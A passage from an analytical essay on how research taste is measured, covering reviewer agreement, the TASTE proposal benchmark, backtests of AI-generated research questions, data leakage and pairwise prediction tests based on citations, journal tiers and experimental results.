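Real reviewers' errors do not seem to be independent. If two committees each averaged three independent reviews with an ICC of 0.50, their average scores should have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation in the 2014 experiment was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence compare this with 0.50, which is the correlation their model implies for single reviews, not committee averages. The observed correlation may be lower than 0.75 because reviewers on the same committee influenced each other.

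This problem was severe in the restaged NIH panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After discussion it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, so discussion had brought each panel to a common view without bringing the panels closer to each other.

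Raters may also disagree because they apply different standards. Suppose half of them judge a project only by its importance and half only by whether it will work, and that all of them apply their own standard without error. If the two standards conflict on 64% of pairs, two raters chosen at random agree 68% of the time, as in the original example. None of this disagreement comes from mistakes, and the pairs on which the standards conflict have no single right answer. A model that doesn't know whose labels it is predicting can score at most 68%, while one that does can score 100%. Adding raters would only show which standard is more common.

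### TASTE: 92 pairs of research proposals

TASTE is the most careful attempt so far to get usable labels from experts who disagree about research proposals. Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton built it at Anthropic and describe it in *Taste* (August 2026). They took 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's research fellowship and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer the questions that might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own and kept 45 in total. Opus 4.6 then wrote many new proposals for each question, and a series of filters cut these to three per question, 135 in all.

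Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, four to each question. They scored every proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher) and stated their confidence. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's scores with those of the two researchers in the other pair who had discussed the same proposals. This avoids the problem with the NIH panels, because agreement that two researchers reached by talking to each other isn't counted.

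Before discussion, researchers agreed on 53% of preferences, hardly better than chance. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of the preferences they held with strong confidence, but on only 49% when all preferences were counted. Without discussion, agreement was 59% for preferences held with strong confidence, and averaging the two discussion partners' scores gave 57%. Discussion therefore seems to increase agreement among people who end up confident, but the 68% rests on only 58 to 65 comparisons. Even if those are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 80%, which by the formula puts the ceiling on scores between 67% and 89%.

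The researchers disagreed for various reasons. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements from the transcripts:

| Main reason for the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
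| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work make up about a third of the cases. These are the kind of error the ceiling derivation assumes, and a conversation can often correct them. When experts expect different facts, at least one side is also in error, but only an experiment would show which. The 21% who weighted the criteria differently are closer to the two camps in the example above.

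To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart. They allowed pairs from different questions, which gave them many more to choose from, and used no proposal more than ten times. This left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals. The "right" answer for each pair is one researcher's preference. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers and four supplied none, so the test depends heavily on the taste of a few people.

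There are two estimates of how well other researchers would do on these pairs. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair and counted the higher score as the preference. This gives 77% agreement on 85 pairs, with the rest tied. It probably understates agreement a little, because one person's 3 may be another's 4. The more usual method uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The summary of *Taste* reports 83% agreement with this method, but on just 50 pairs.

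### How the models did

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 (59%) and Grok 4.5 (58%). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. If the researchers and the labels are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the researchers' score of 77% implies a true accuracy of about 87%, and Fable 5's 60% implies about 64%.

However, the test is too small to show much about individual models. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best of them would score about 60% on average. The order of the models is also odd, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56%, ahead of Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%. The evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess is stronger, because its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

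The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers also depends on four proposals that appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without them, the researchers' estimated agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. Another part of the gap comes from the 18 pairs in which both proposals answer the same question. When Fable 5 could see the question, it got only 31% of these pairs right, compared with 69% of pairs from different questions. The models tended to reward proposals for sticking closely to the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

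The published TASTE scores only cover models released up to July 2026. They include Opus 5, which slightly outperformed the human experts at directing experiments in TasteVal, but not Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which did better than Opus 5 on that task. Still, Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, which shows that a model can be good at running a project without agreeing with these researchers about which project to run.

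One objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A researcher choosing a four-month project would take longer and would probably look up earlier work. The models saw the proposals and the scoring guide, and wrote a paragraph of explanation before answering. More time might have raised both scores. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning effort, which suggests that more time would help some models, but most of the others did not improve consistently.

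The models also worked alone, while the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague before settling on their scores. Researchers working alone had agreed with each other only 53% of the time, though on a broader and harder set of pairs.

### What filtering removes

Baig and colleagues had a good reason to filter. Errors in the labels squeeze scores together: if labels are right with probability $a$, a true difference between two models shrinks by a factor of $2a-1$. The number of pairs needed to detect it grows by roughly

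$$\frac{1}{(2a-1)^2} = \frac{1}{2A-1}$$

A test needs about 1.9 times as many pairs at 77% agreement as it would with perfect labels, and about 17 times as many at 53%. The team ran into this problem in a side study comparing their AI-written proposals with human ones. Each side won about half the time, but the raters also agreed with each other only about half the time. With labels that noisy, the result would have been close to a draw even if one side's proposals had been much better.

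But filtering leaves only the easy pairs. Before filtering, 72% of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3, and two such proposals cannot form a pair in a test that requires a gap of two points. Neither can a 4 and a 5, so TASTE never tests the choice between two strong proposals, which a research group with limited money often faces. The higher agreement also does not mean that the researchers became better judges. In the earlier example of easy pairs and coin flips, dropping the coin flips would raise agreement from 75% to 100% without changing anybody's judgment.

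Other evidence suggests that experts agree least where the choice is most consequential. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that, in one set of grant reviews, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Part of this gap arises because a little noise can displace a large share of a small group of winners. But Beygelzimer and colleagues found the same pattern at NeurIPS after correcting for chance. Agreement was 35% better than a lottery at the real acceptance threshold, but would have been only 8% better if the conference had accepted only the papers its committees chose for special presentation.

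Funding panels also have trouble telling strong applications apart. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of NIH grants in which review scores barely predicted later success among applications ranked between the top 2% and the top 20%. The usual funding cutoff lies within that range. A test that drops contested cases would leave out many of the decisions panels find hardest.

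Baig and colleagues recommend that future tests give raters proposals closer to their own specialties. Those raters should misread less and know more of the earlier work, but the Norwegian specialists disagreed more than general reviewers did, so agreement may not rise much. A tester could instead keep the contested pairs and report them separately. TASTE has 16 such pairs out of 92, where most of the other researchers' scores favored the proposal that the label marks as worse. Fable 5 agreed with the label on 9 of the 16, and the other 7 count as mistakes in its score.

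## Proposing questions: backtests against what researchers did next

If experts can't agree on which questions are good, a tester can wait and see what becomes of them. Waiting takes years, so several researchers have used backtests instead. They give a system only the papers that existed at some earlier date, ask it what to study next, and compare its suggestions with the papers that came afterwards. The method comes from finance, where traders test a strategy on old prices before risking money on it.

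### The procedure, and where it can go wrong

A backtest has five steps:

1. Fix a cutoff date. If it is too recent, researchers have had no time to respond, and good questions look ignored.
2. Restrict the evidence to what existed before the cutoff. Handing over only old papers isn't enough when the system is a language model, because it may have read the later ones in training. This problem is called leakage.
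3. Generate the questions and freeze them. Anyone who edits them later, knowing what happened, can steer them towards it.
4. Match each question to later papers. Usually a program converts the texts to lists of numbers and retrieves the papers whose numbers are most similar. A language model may then judge whether they really fit. A vague question can match almost anything, and a precise one can miss a paper that uses different words.
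5. Score the matches. The tester has to decide what a match is worth, and what to do with questions that matched nothing.

### HindSight

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) set the cutoff at June 2023 and had Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B write 200 research ideas on ten topics in AI. For half the ideas, the model started from a real paper and could look up others from before the cutoff. For the other half, it received only the topic's name. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025 for matches.

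Each later paper $p$ has an impact score

$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat{c}(p) + 0.4\,v(p)$$

where $\hat{c}(p)$ is its citation count, rescaled so that the most cited paper gets 1 and the least cited gets 0, and $v(p)$ is 1 if it appeared at one of seven top conferences and 0 if not. An idea's score is the highest $h$ among the papers that match it, or 0 if none do. For example, matching a top-conference paper with a fifth of the leader's citations earns 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.52.

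The ideas written with access to the literature scored 0.297 on average, and the others scored 0.119. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same scores (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10).

Most of the gap comes from the share of ideas that matched anything, which was 81% with the literature and 42% without it. Among ideas that did match, the average scores are much closer, at about 0.37 and 0.28. The median score with the literature was 0.403, which almost certainly means a top-conference paper with very few citations compared with the leader. The score therefore mostly reflects whether an idea resembles a conference paper.

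Jiang chose a similarity threshold of 0.96, partly because it separated the two groups well. Almost all similarities between AI texts fell between 0.91 and 0.98. The literature group's average is only 1.1 times the other group's at a threshold of 0.93, but 3.8 times at 0.965. The literature group had the higher average throughout this range, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the headline ratio of 2.5.

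Jiang also found that ideas the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower. The correlation was −0.29 among ideas written with the literature and −0.14 among those written without it, though the latter could be chance. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new. That may be true, but a perfect judge of novelty could produce the same correlation, since an idea unlike existing work is also less likely to resemble later papers.

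The more serious problem is leakage. To prevent it, the model's training data has to end before the cutoff, but Llama's ran to December 2023, six months after it. Jiang mistakenly presents this gap as a safety margin. About a fifth of the scoring period falls within the model's training period. One of Jiang's showcase matches is IP-Adapter, an image-generation paper with 1,397 citations. It came out in August 2023, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. Papers from the leaked months also carry extra weight in the score, because they have had the longest time to collect citations.

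Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so leakage doesn't by itself explain the gap between them. But a model may recall follow-up work more readily when given a specific paper than when given a topic name. Rescoring the ideas against papers from 2024 onwards would remove much of the doubt. Until then, HindSight shows that ideas written with access to the literature look more like later papers, but it doesn't show that the model foresaw them.

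### When every question counts as engaged

Mao (2026), in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, built a system that looks for open questions about the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system. It extracts claims from papers and searches for pairs that seem to conflict. A human reviewer must then check the candidates, because only one of the 16 examined was a real contradiction. For the backtest, Mao set the cutoff at the end of 2020, obtained ten questions and had a language model compare them with 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026. In that period, researchers had answered two of the questions, made progress on seven and posed the remaining one without resolving it. Mao calls it the central quantitative result that no question was ignored.

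The best of the ten questions concerns the planet HD 209458 b. A 2017 analysis had found surprisingly little water in its atmosphere, and the question was whether this was real or an artifact of the method. By 2025, new analyses had found a normal amount, overturning the 2017 claim.

However, the system's original wording assumed the low figure was correct, and a human editor rewrote it before the questions were frozen. Editors working in 2026 can know what researchers later found. Mao published a log of the edits and argues that this one did not introduce the answer. Hindsight is clearer in another of the ten questions, which asks whether the James Webb Space Telescope has confirmed predictions made before its launch. The telescope launched in December 2021, a year after the cutoff.

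Every question succeeded, so the measure can't show which questions are better. Mao gave two reasons for the perfect score besides the quality of the questions. The questions were about planets that astronomers already observe heavily, and Mao had collected the later papers with searches that named those planets. The test also lacked a comparison with simpler methods.

Five days later, Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, supplied one, using a larger collection of later papers:

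| Source of the questions | Number | Engaged | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting of GPT-4.1 | 125 | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Open questions taken from review papers | 49 | 92% | 22% | 0% |
| "Does it hold up?" for highly cited papers | 125 | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Conflicting findings, fixed template | 125 | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Conflicting findings, worded by GPT-4.1 | 125 | 74% | 39% | 13% |
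| "Does it hold up?" for random papers | 125 | 73% | 11% | 0% |

Later work engaged with 73% of the questions about randomly chosen papers. At these rates, ten questions from plain prompting would all count as engaged about two times in three, so a perfect score on ten is very weak evidence that a system beats prompting. The score also fell to nine when Mao reran the ten questions without human review of the labels, and to eight against the larger collection.

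With enough questions, engagement separates the random ones from most of the others. But plain prompting scores highest, because broad questions relate to a lot of later work. Only 5% of the prompted questions named a particular object such as a planet, compared with at least 95% of those built on conflicting findings. The judge's standard was also loose. When Mao gave it papers retrieved for a different question, it still counted 20% of questions as engaged, compared with 74% with the right papers.

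The share of questions answered is more informative, but only if it is compared with the 11% for random questions. On this measure, plain prompting was not clearly better than chance.

### A pipeline without a language model

The questions about conflicting findings come from pairs of old abstracts about the same object, one reporting a substance and the other failing to find it. A simple program searches for these pairs. In one version, a fixed template turns each pair into a question, so no language model's memory of later papers can leak into it. In the other version, GPT-4.1 words the question.

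Later papers answered 25% of the template questions and 15% of those from plain prompting. They also refuted three premises of the template questions and none of the others. Mao concludes that the ability to anticipate research comes mainly from the structure of the old evidence, not from what a language model has learned. But the difference in answers could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and other results from the same study count against this conclusion.

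Mao repeated the comparison with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024, using about 50 questions per method each time. Plain prompting did better than the template at three of the four cutoffs. Across all four, later papers answered 15% of the prompted questions and 9% of the template questions, and refuted none of the template questions' premises. Two other judge models checked a sample of the original questions and found none answered from either method. It is therefore unsettled whether the pipeline without a language model beats plain prompting.

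The evidence for the version worded by GPT-4.1 is much better. It had more questions answered than plain prompting at every cutoff, and later work refuted 10% of its premises compared with 1%. But the template version used the same pairs of abstracts, so a good part of this success must come from the wording. Mao's explanation is that a crisp either/or question is easier to judge. Writing such questions is a skill and part of scoping, but it means the backtest score reflects both the choice of question and its wording.

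### What counts as a match

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IdeaForecastBench, which has the most trials of these backtests. Built from machine learning papers, it combines 52 topics with 12 monthly cutoffs, from July 2024 to June 2025, to make 624 episodes. In each episode, a model uses the topic's earlier papers to propose five ideas, which the test compares with papers from roughly the next four months.

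For each idea, a program retrieves the ten most similar papers. GPT-4.1-mini then scores each paper from 0 to 3 on three points: whether it tackles the same problem ($P$), uses the same method ($M$) and contains the idea's specific novelty ($S$). A match requires

$$P + M \ge 5 \quad\text{and}\quad S \ge 2$$

GPT-4.1 produced at least one matching idea in 49% of episodes when it read up to 20 recent abstracts, and in 76% when it first condensed up to 60 recent papers into a paragraph and worked from that. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reached 95% with the same method.

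Qwen2.5-7B may lead partly because its ideas are more general. In a blind rating of a sample of the ideas, on a scale from 0 (very specific) to 12 (very general), Qwen's averaged 6.6 and GPT-4.1's 3.6. Over the whole sample, the most general ideas matched a later paper 41% of the time and the most specific 21%. Li and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of Qwen's lead comes from vagueness. Qwen still leads when they require $S = 3$, but that rule is about how well a paper fits an idea, and a paper can fit a vague idea perfectly.

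Making the same rule stricter by requiring $S = 3$ cuts the success rate of a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 5%.

HindSight, by contrast, penalizes vagueness. Its similarity threshold requires a detailed match, so sweeping proposals for "unified approaches" matched nothing and scored zero. In the astronomy test, broad questions did very well on engagement and badly on answers. Vagueness can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on the matching rule. It helps to rate how specific each idea is before looking at outcomes, as Li and colleagues did, and to report that rating next to the match rate.

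People do not agree on matches either. For 90 of the astronomy questions, a non-expert author of the tested system and a professional annotation team independently judged what had become of each. Their kappa was 0.17, about half that of the NeurIPS committees. Eight annotators who matched ideas to papers for Li and colleagues had a kappa of 0.135. Backtests therefore still depend on opinions about whether a later paper answers a question, even though they are meant to replace opinions about the question's value with facts about what happened.

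Using models as judges can hide this. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60 on the astronomy questions, but each had a kappa of only 0.21 with the professional team. Mao blames the four-way classification of outcomes more than the judges, and wants to replace it with fewer labels and with conditions that a reader can check. Until then, Mao considers comparisons under a single judge defensible, but not the absolute rates.

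### Leakage, and models that have read only old text

One way to look for leakage is to compare a model's results at cutoffs before and after its training data ends. GPT-4.1's data ends in June 2024. In Mao's four-cutoff test, later papers answered 14.7% of its prompted questions when it could have read those papers and 16.0% when it could not. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison and found a difference of 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from −5.3 to 8.5. Leakage may therefore matter little in these two tests. But the periods also differ in topics and numbers of papers, and a model can ask broad questions about a busy field without having seen later papers. Neither result rules out leakage in HindSight, where a high score depends on close resemblance to particular papers.

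A more radical solution is to train a model only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. They also want to test whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter or Turing's theory of computation, but they had no results on this to report when they released talkie.

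Levine and colleagues describe models of this type as "contamination-free by construction", but talkie is not. It can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and it sometimes correctly answers questions about the 1950s, according to a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*). Levine and colleagues explain that later facts can slip in through documents with wrong dates, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. They also used recent Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, which made some of its behavior modern.

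The same report describes how Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried to get a model trained only on text from before 1900 to arrive at modern physics. Hla gave the model, Machina Mirabilis, observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and it tended to imitate the phrases of old physics without connecting the observations.

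Even if the model had succeeded, it would have been hard to give it all the credit, because Hla chose the observations and supplied the thought experiment. Csikszentmihalyi made a similar objection to Simon's discovery program.

The best-known test of this kind comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. 张 reports that attempts so far have fallen well short of such a breakthrough.

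These failures are weak evidence about what stronger models could do. Talkie performs worse than a model of the same design that Levine and colleagues trained on the modern web, even on questions that make sense in 1930. Poor scans are probably part of the reason. A model trained on the output of conventional text recognition learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. For now, testers have to choose between a model that hasn't seen later research and one that is good at science, but Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

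The other solution is to wait for new papers. On August 17, 2026, Mao froze 200 questions from four automatic methods to compare with papers from 2027 to 2030. No model that existed in August can have been trained on those papers, but the results will not be available before 2031.

### Questions nobody pursued

Even without leakage, backtests would have a more basic problem, because the later literature doesn't show whether a question nobody pursued would have led to a discovery or a dead end. HindSight gives such an idea zero, the same as if researchers had tried it and found it worthless. But researchers may have passed it over because they lacked money or the right instrument. Mao points out that if the James Webb telescope had been delayed by five years, the question that depended on it would have counted as ignored, though the question would have been just as good.

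Jiang acknowledges that a score of zero does not mean an idea is bad, since matching work may appear later or fall outside the ten topics. Yet Jiang labels ideas "overhyped" when the language model judge liked them but they scored poorly in the backtest. One such idea, a game-theoretic approach to aligning groups of AI agents, received 8 out of 10 from the judge and matched no paper. Jiang believes it was too vague, which may be right, but the lack of a match doesn't show that.

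HindSight's figures allow a rough check on how much the zeros matter. Let $x$ be the average score that the unmatched ideas would have earned if someone had pursued them, and suppose it is the same for both groups. The group with access to the literature had 19% unmatched ideas and the other group 58%, so their averages would be

$$0.297 + 0.19x \quad\text{and}\quad 0.119 + 0.58x$$

These are equal when $x$ is about 0.46. The ideas that did match averaged only 0.37 and 0.28, so the ranking would reverse only if the neglected ideas were better than the pursued ones. That seems unlikely, so the ranking probably holds. But the gap could be much smaller, and nobody can measure $x$ without doing the research. If $x$ were 0.28, the averages would be 0.35 and 0.28, and the ratio between them would fall from 2.5 to about 1.2.

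Even when a proposed question matches later research, the match rewards a system for forecasting what the field will do, not for helping it do better. Suppose answering a question is worth $w$, and researchers would pursue it without the system's suggestion with probability $r$. A backtest that awards $w$ for a match gives the question an expected score of $rw$, but proposing it adds only about $(1-r)w$, assuming someone acts on the suggestion and ignoring any gain in speed. A question with $w = 10$ and $r = 0.9$ scores 9 and contributes 1, while one with $w = 5$ and $r = 0$ scores 0 and contributes 5. A research group choosing its next project should prefer the second question, but a system trained to do well on backtests would learn to propose the first.

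The researchers who built these tests accept much of this. Jiang considers the bias towards conformity acceptable in a test of whether ideas anticipate real trends. Li and colleagues claim to measure only whether papers fitting the ideas appeared, not the ideas' scientific value. Mao grants in the first astronomy paper that a question everyone was about to ask would score well, and that a question nobody took up might still be valuable.

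Mao's second paper defends engagement as a stand-in for one part of a question's value and proposes two measures on which it is harder to score well by following fashion. One is the share of questions whose premise later work refutes. This standard is demanding, but it depends on someone checking the premise, and astronomers check famous results more often than obscure ones. Simply asking whether highly cited findings hold up caught four refutations in 125 questions. The other measure is lead time, or how many years before researchers a system poses a question. Lead time comes closest to measuring what a system adds, but Mao has no figures for it yet because someone would first have to establish when astronomers began asking each question. Even then, it could be measured only for questions that somebody eventually asked.

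## Ranking candidate questions by citations, acceptance and experimental results

In a backtest, the system writes its own questions, and someone must then judge whether later papers match them. A pairwise test avoids that judgment by using existing candidates whose outcomes are already on record. The tester describes two candidates without their outcomes, asks the system which did better, and checks its answer against the record. Researchers have built such tests using citation counts, which journal accepted a paper, and which of two methods performed better in experiments.

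Both candidates have to exist, so the test leaves out questions that nobody pursued. This drawback may matter less than it seems, because *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that experts gave the worst ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

### What a pairwise score means

Language models often favor an option because of its position, such as being listed first. Several of these tests therefore show each pair in both orders and give credit only if the model picks the right candidate both times. Under this rule, a model that chooses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first option scores 0%.

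Suppose a model scores $s$ under this rule and contradicts itself on a share $i$ of the pairs. On those pairs it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its ordinary accuracy is

$$a = s + \frac{i}{2}$$

A model that scores 51% could therefore have an ordinary accuracy anywhere from 51%, if it never contradicts itself, to about 76%, if all its failures are contradictions.

### Citations

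Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built SciJudgeBench from 2.1 million preprints. The two papers in each pair come from the same subfield and a similar date, because some fields cite more than others and older papers have had longer to collect citations. In the 720,341 training pairs, 83% of which are in physics, one paper has at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap is at least 30% of the higher count. The 1,000 test pairs have wider gaps of at least 32 citations and 50% of the higher count.

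The models receive titles, abstracts and dates. Tong and colleagues trained several open models by rewarding them for picking the more cited paper. Qwen3-30B, which has 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, but 1,000 pairs are too few to show which model is better. The smallest model improved from 5.3% to 61.9%, but it started far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so much of its gain probably came from learning to give usable, consistent answers.

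A model might also remember which papers became famous. Memory seems to be a weak guide, since *LLM-Metrics* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.15 between how strongly a model remembers a paper and how often others cite it. Tong and colleagues have better evidence against this explanation. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, their trained 30B model scored 83.1% and the untrained version 71.7%. They ran no leading commercial model on these pairs. The untrained version came out at the end of July 2025, and on the 194 pairs from September to December the scores were 81.4% and 69.6%. The model had not read these later papers, so it was predicting rather than remembering. But Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026, when the 2025 papers were about 7 to 19 months old, so the results show only that the model can predict early citations.

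Leading models did much worse in *TastyBench*, which also uses citations. Its 38 papers all date from early 2024 and all propose reinforcement learning methods for improving language models at mathematics, coding and reasoning. The true ranking uses the slope $b$ of a line fitted to each paper's citations over its first 15 months:

$$C(t) = a + bt$$

A language model first summarized the approach in each abstract in one paragraph, leaving out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared these paragraphs in pairs and chose one from each. The team turned the choices into Elo ratings, as in chess, and measured how well these correlated with the true ranking. All three models did about equally badly, even when the prompt explicitly asked which project would collect citations faster. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read the full introduction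 and methods, which often discuss the results. The team concluded that the models do not have superhuman taste, but it had no human scores for comparison.

The two tests conflict less than they seem to. SciJudgeBench leaves out pairs with similar citation counts and shows the whole abstract, which usually includes the findings. *TastyBench* keeps such pairs, admits only papers with at least 20 citations and hides the findings. Its setup is closer to that of a researcher choosing a project, who has no findings yet. I would therefore give its poor result more weight on this question if it were based on more than 38 papers.

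### Journal decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, consider a journal's judgment of a paper a better label than its citations. They argue that citations take years to build up, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and are not available to reviewers when they decide.

The researchers collected articles published after June 2025 in eight social sciences and had experts sort the journals into four tiers. They reduced each article to a pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing, then asked models to name the journal's tier, which random guessing would get right 25% of the time.

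In management, the only field with a human comparison, 11 leading models averaged 31.1% on 120 pitches. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually. Their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, excluding 31 ties. A model with only 4 billion parameters scored 59.2% after fine-tuning (further training) on 4,479 other pitches labeled by tier. Across the eight fields, the best fine-tuned model scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. GPT-5.5 averaged 30.9% without fine-tuning.

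These results do not establish that the small model judges research better than the editors, because it was trained on thousands of examples of the exact label, while each pitch had only about three expert ratings. The label is also the journal's tier rather than a rating of the article, and journals differ in subject and style as well as in standing. When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, the score of a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had apparently relied on the framing. The larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, which is better evidence that the idea itself helps predict the tier.

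This test comes closest in this section to asking a model to judge a question on its own. But journal editors and reviewers also saw the methods and results. A paper with an excellent question but poor data may end up in a low tier, and a model that correctly rates the question highly is then marked wrong.

### Experimental results

The third kind of record, experimental results, has the firmest factual basis because anyone with the money can rerun the experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked which of two methods would do better on a set of benchmarks, such as which of two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety training succeeds more often. They took both results from the same conference paper so that the conditions were comparable, and counted the method that won on more benchmarks as better.

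A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that could also look up older papers scored 77.0% on 1,585 pairs of methods, each including at least one method that appeared after the model's training data ended. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. But they counted a pair as correct only if the model gave the right answer with the methods shown in both orders, so 51% matches guessing only if the model hardly ever contradicted itself. Its accuracy with each order scored separately could be as high as 76%.

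They also recruited 25 researchers in language processing, who judged 45 pairs in groups of five. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the fine-tuned system. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the system runs from about 50% to 77%. The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues describe as similar to the agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS. That comparison makes the experts look more consistent than they were, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time.

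The most realistic trial used unpublished projects from the study by Si and colleagues, about half of them proposed by a language model. Other researchers had carried them out, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system picked the winner in 21 of 33 comparisons (63.6%), but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Each comparison was also between a new idea and an existing baseline, so a model that had only learned how often new ideas beat baselines might do well without being able to tell a good idea from a bad one.

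Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, each tied to one benchmark. Their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.1% and GPT-5 scored 61.1%, but the test methods came from the same leaderboards and years as the training methods. On 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the fine-tuned model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 46.0%. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model a lot about particular benchmarks. Some of what it learned does carry over, since a version trained to reason before answering scored 67.5% on a test set from Wen and colleagues.

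Both of these tests measure skill at choosing an approach, not at choosing a question. Someone has already decided that the benchmark is worth doing well on, and the model only predicts which method will do better. For the hospital, this would mean predicting whether phone calls or home visits prevent more returns, after it has already decided that preventing returns is the aim. The skill is valuable and could save a laboratory a lot of computing.

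### Why the same models look strong on one label and weak on another

| Recorded outcome | Source | Without fine-tuning | Best after training | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More citations | Tong and colleagues | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | 25% |
| Journal tier, four options | Gong and colleagues | 38.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 59.2% | 25% |
| Journal tier, two options | Gong and colleagues | 78.7% (GPT-5.2) | 84.3% | 50% |
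| Wins on more benchmarks | Wen and colleagues | about 51% (GPT-4.1) | 77.0% | 25% |
| Higher score on one benchmark | Mule and colleagues | 61.1% (GPT-5) | 77.1% | 25% |

In the two rows on journal tiers, both from management, scores depended heavily on the form of the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right tier 38.8% of the time, but when shown two pitches side by side, it picked the one from the better journal 77.3% of the time. Most of the leading models used the scale poorly. Six of the 11 never chose the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. A model that puts every pitch in one tier scores 25%, even if it could rank the pitches well.

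The human experts had a milder version of the same problem. Their agreement on the exact tier was close to zero (a kappa of 0.047), but rose to 0.31 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. They shared a rough sense of which pitches were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places.

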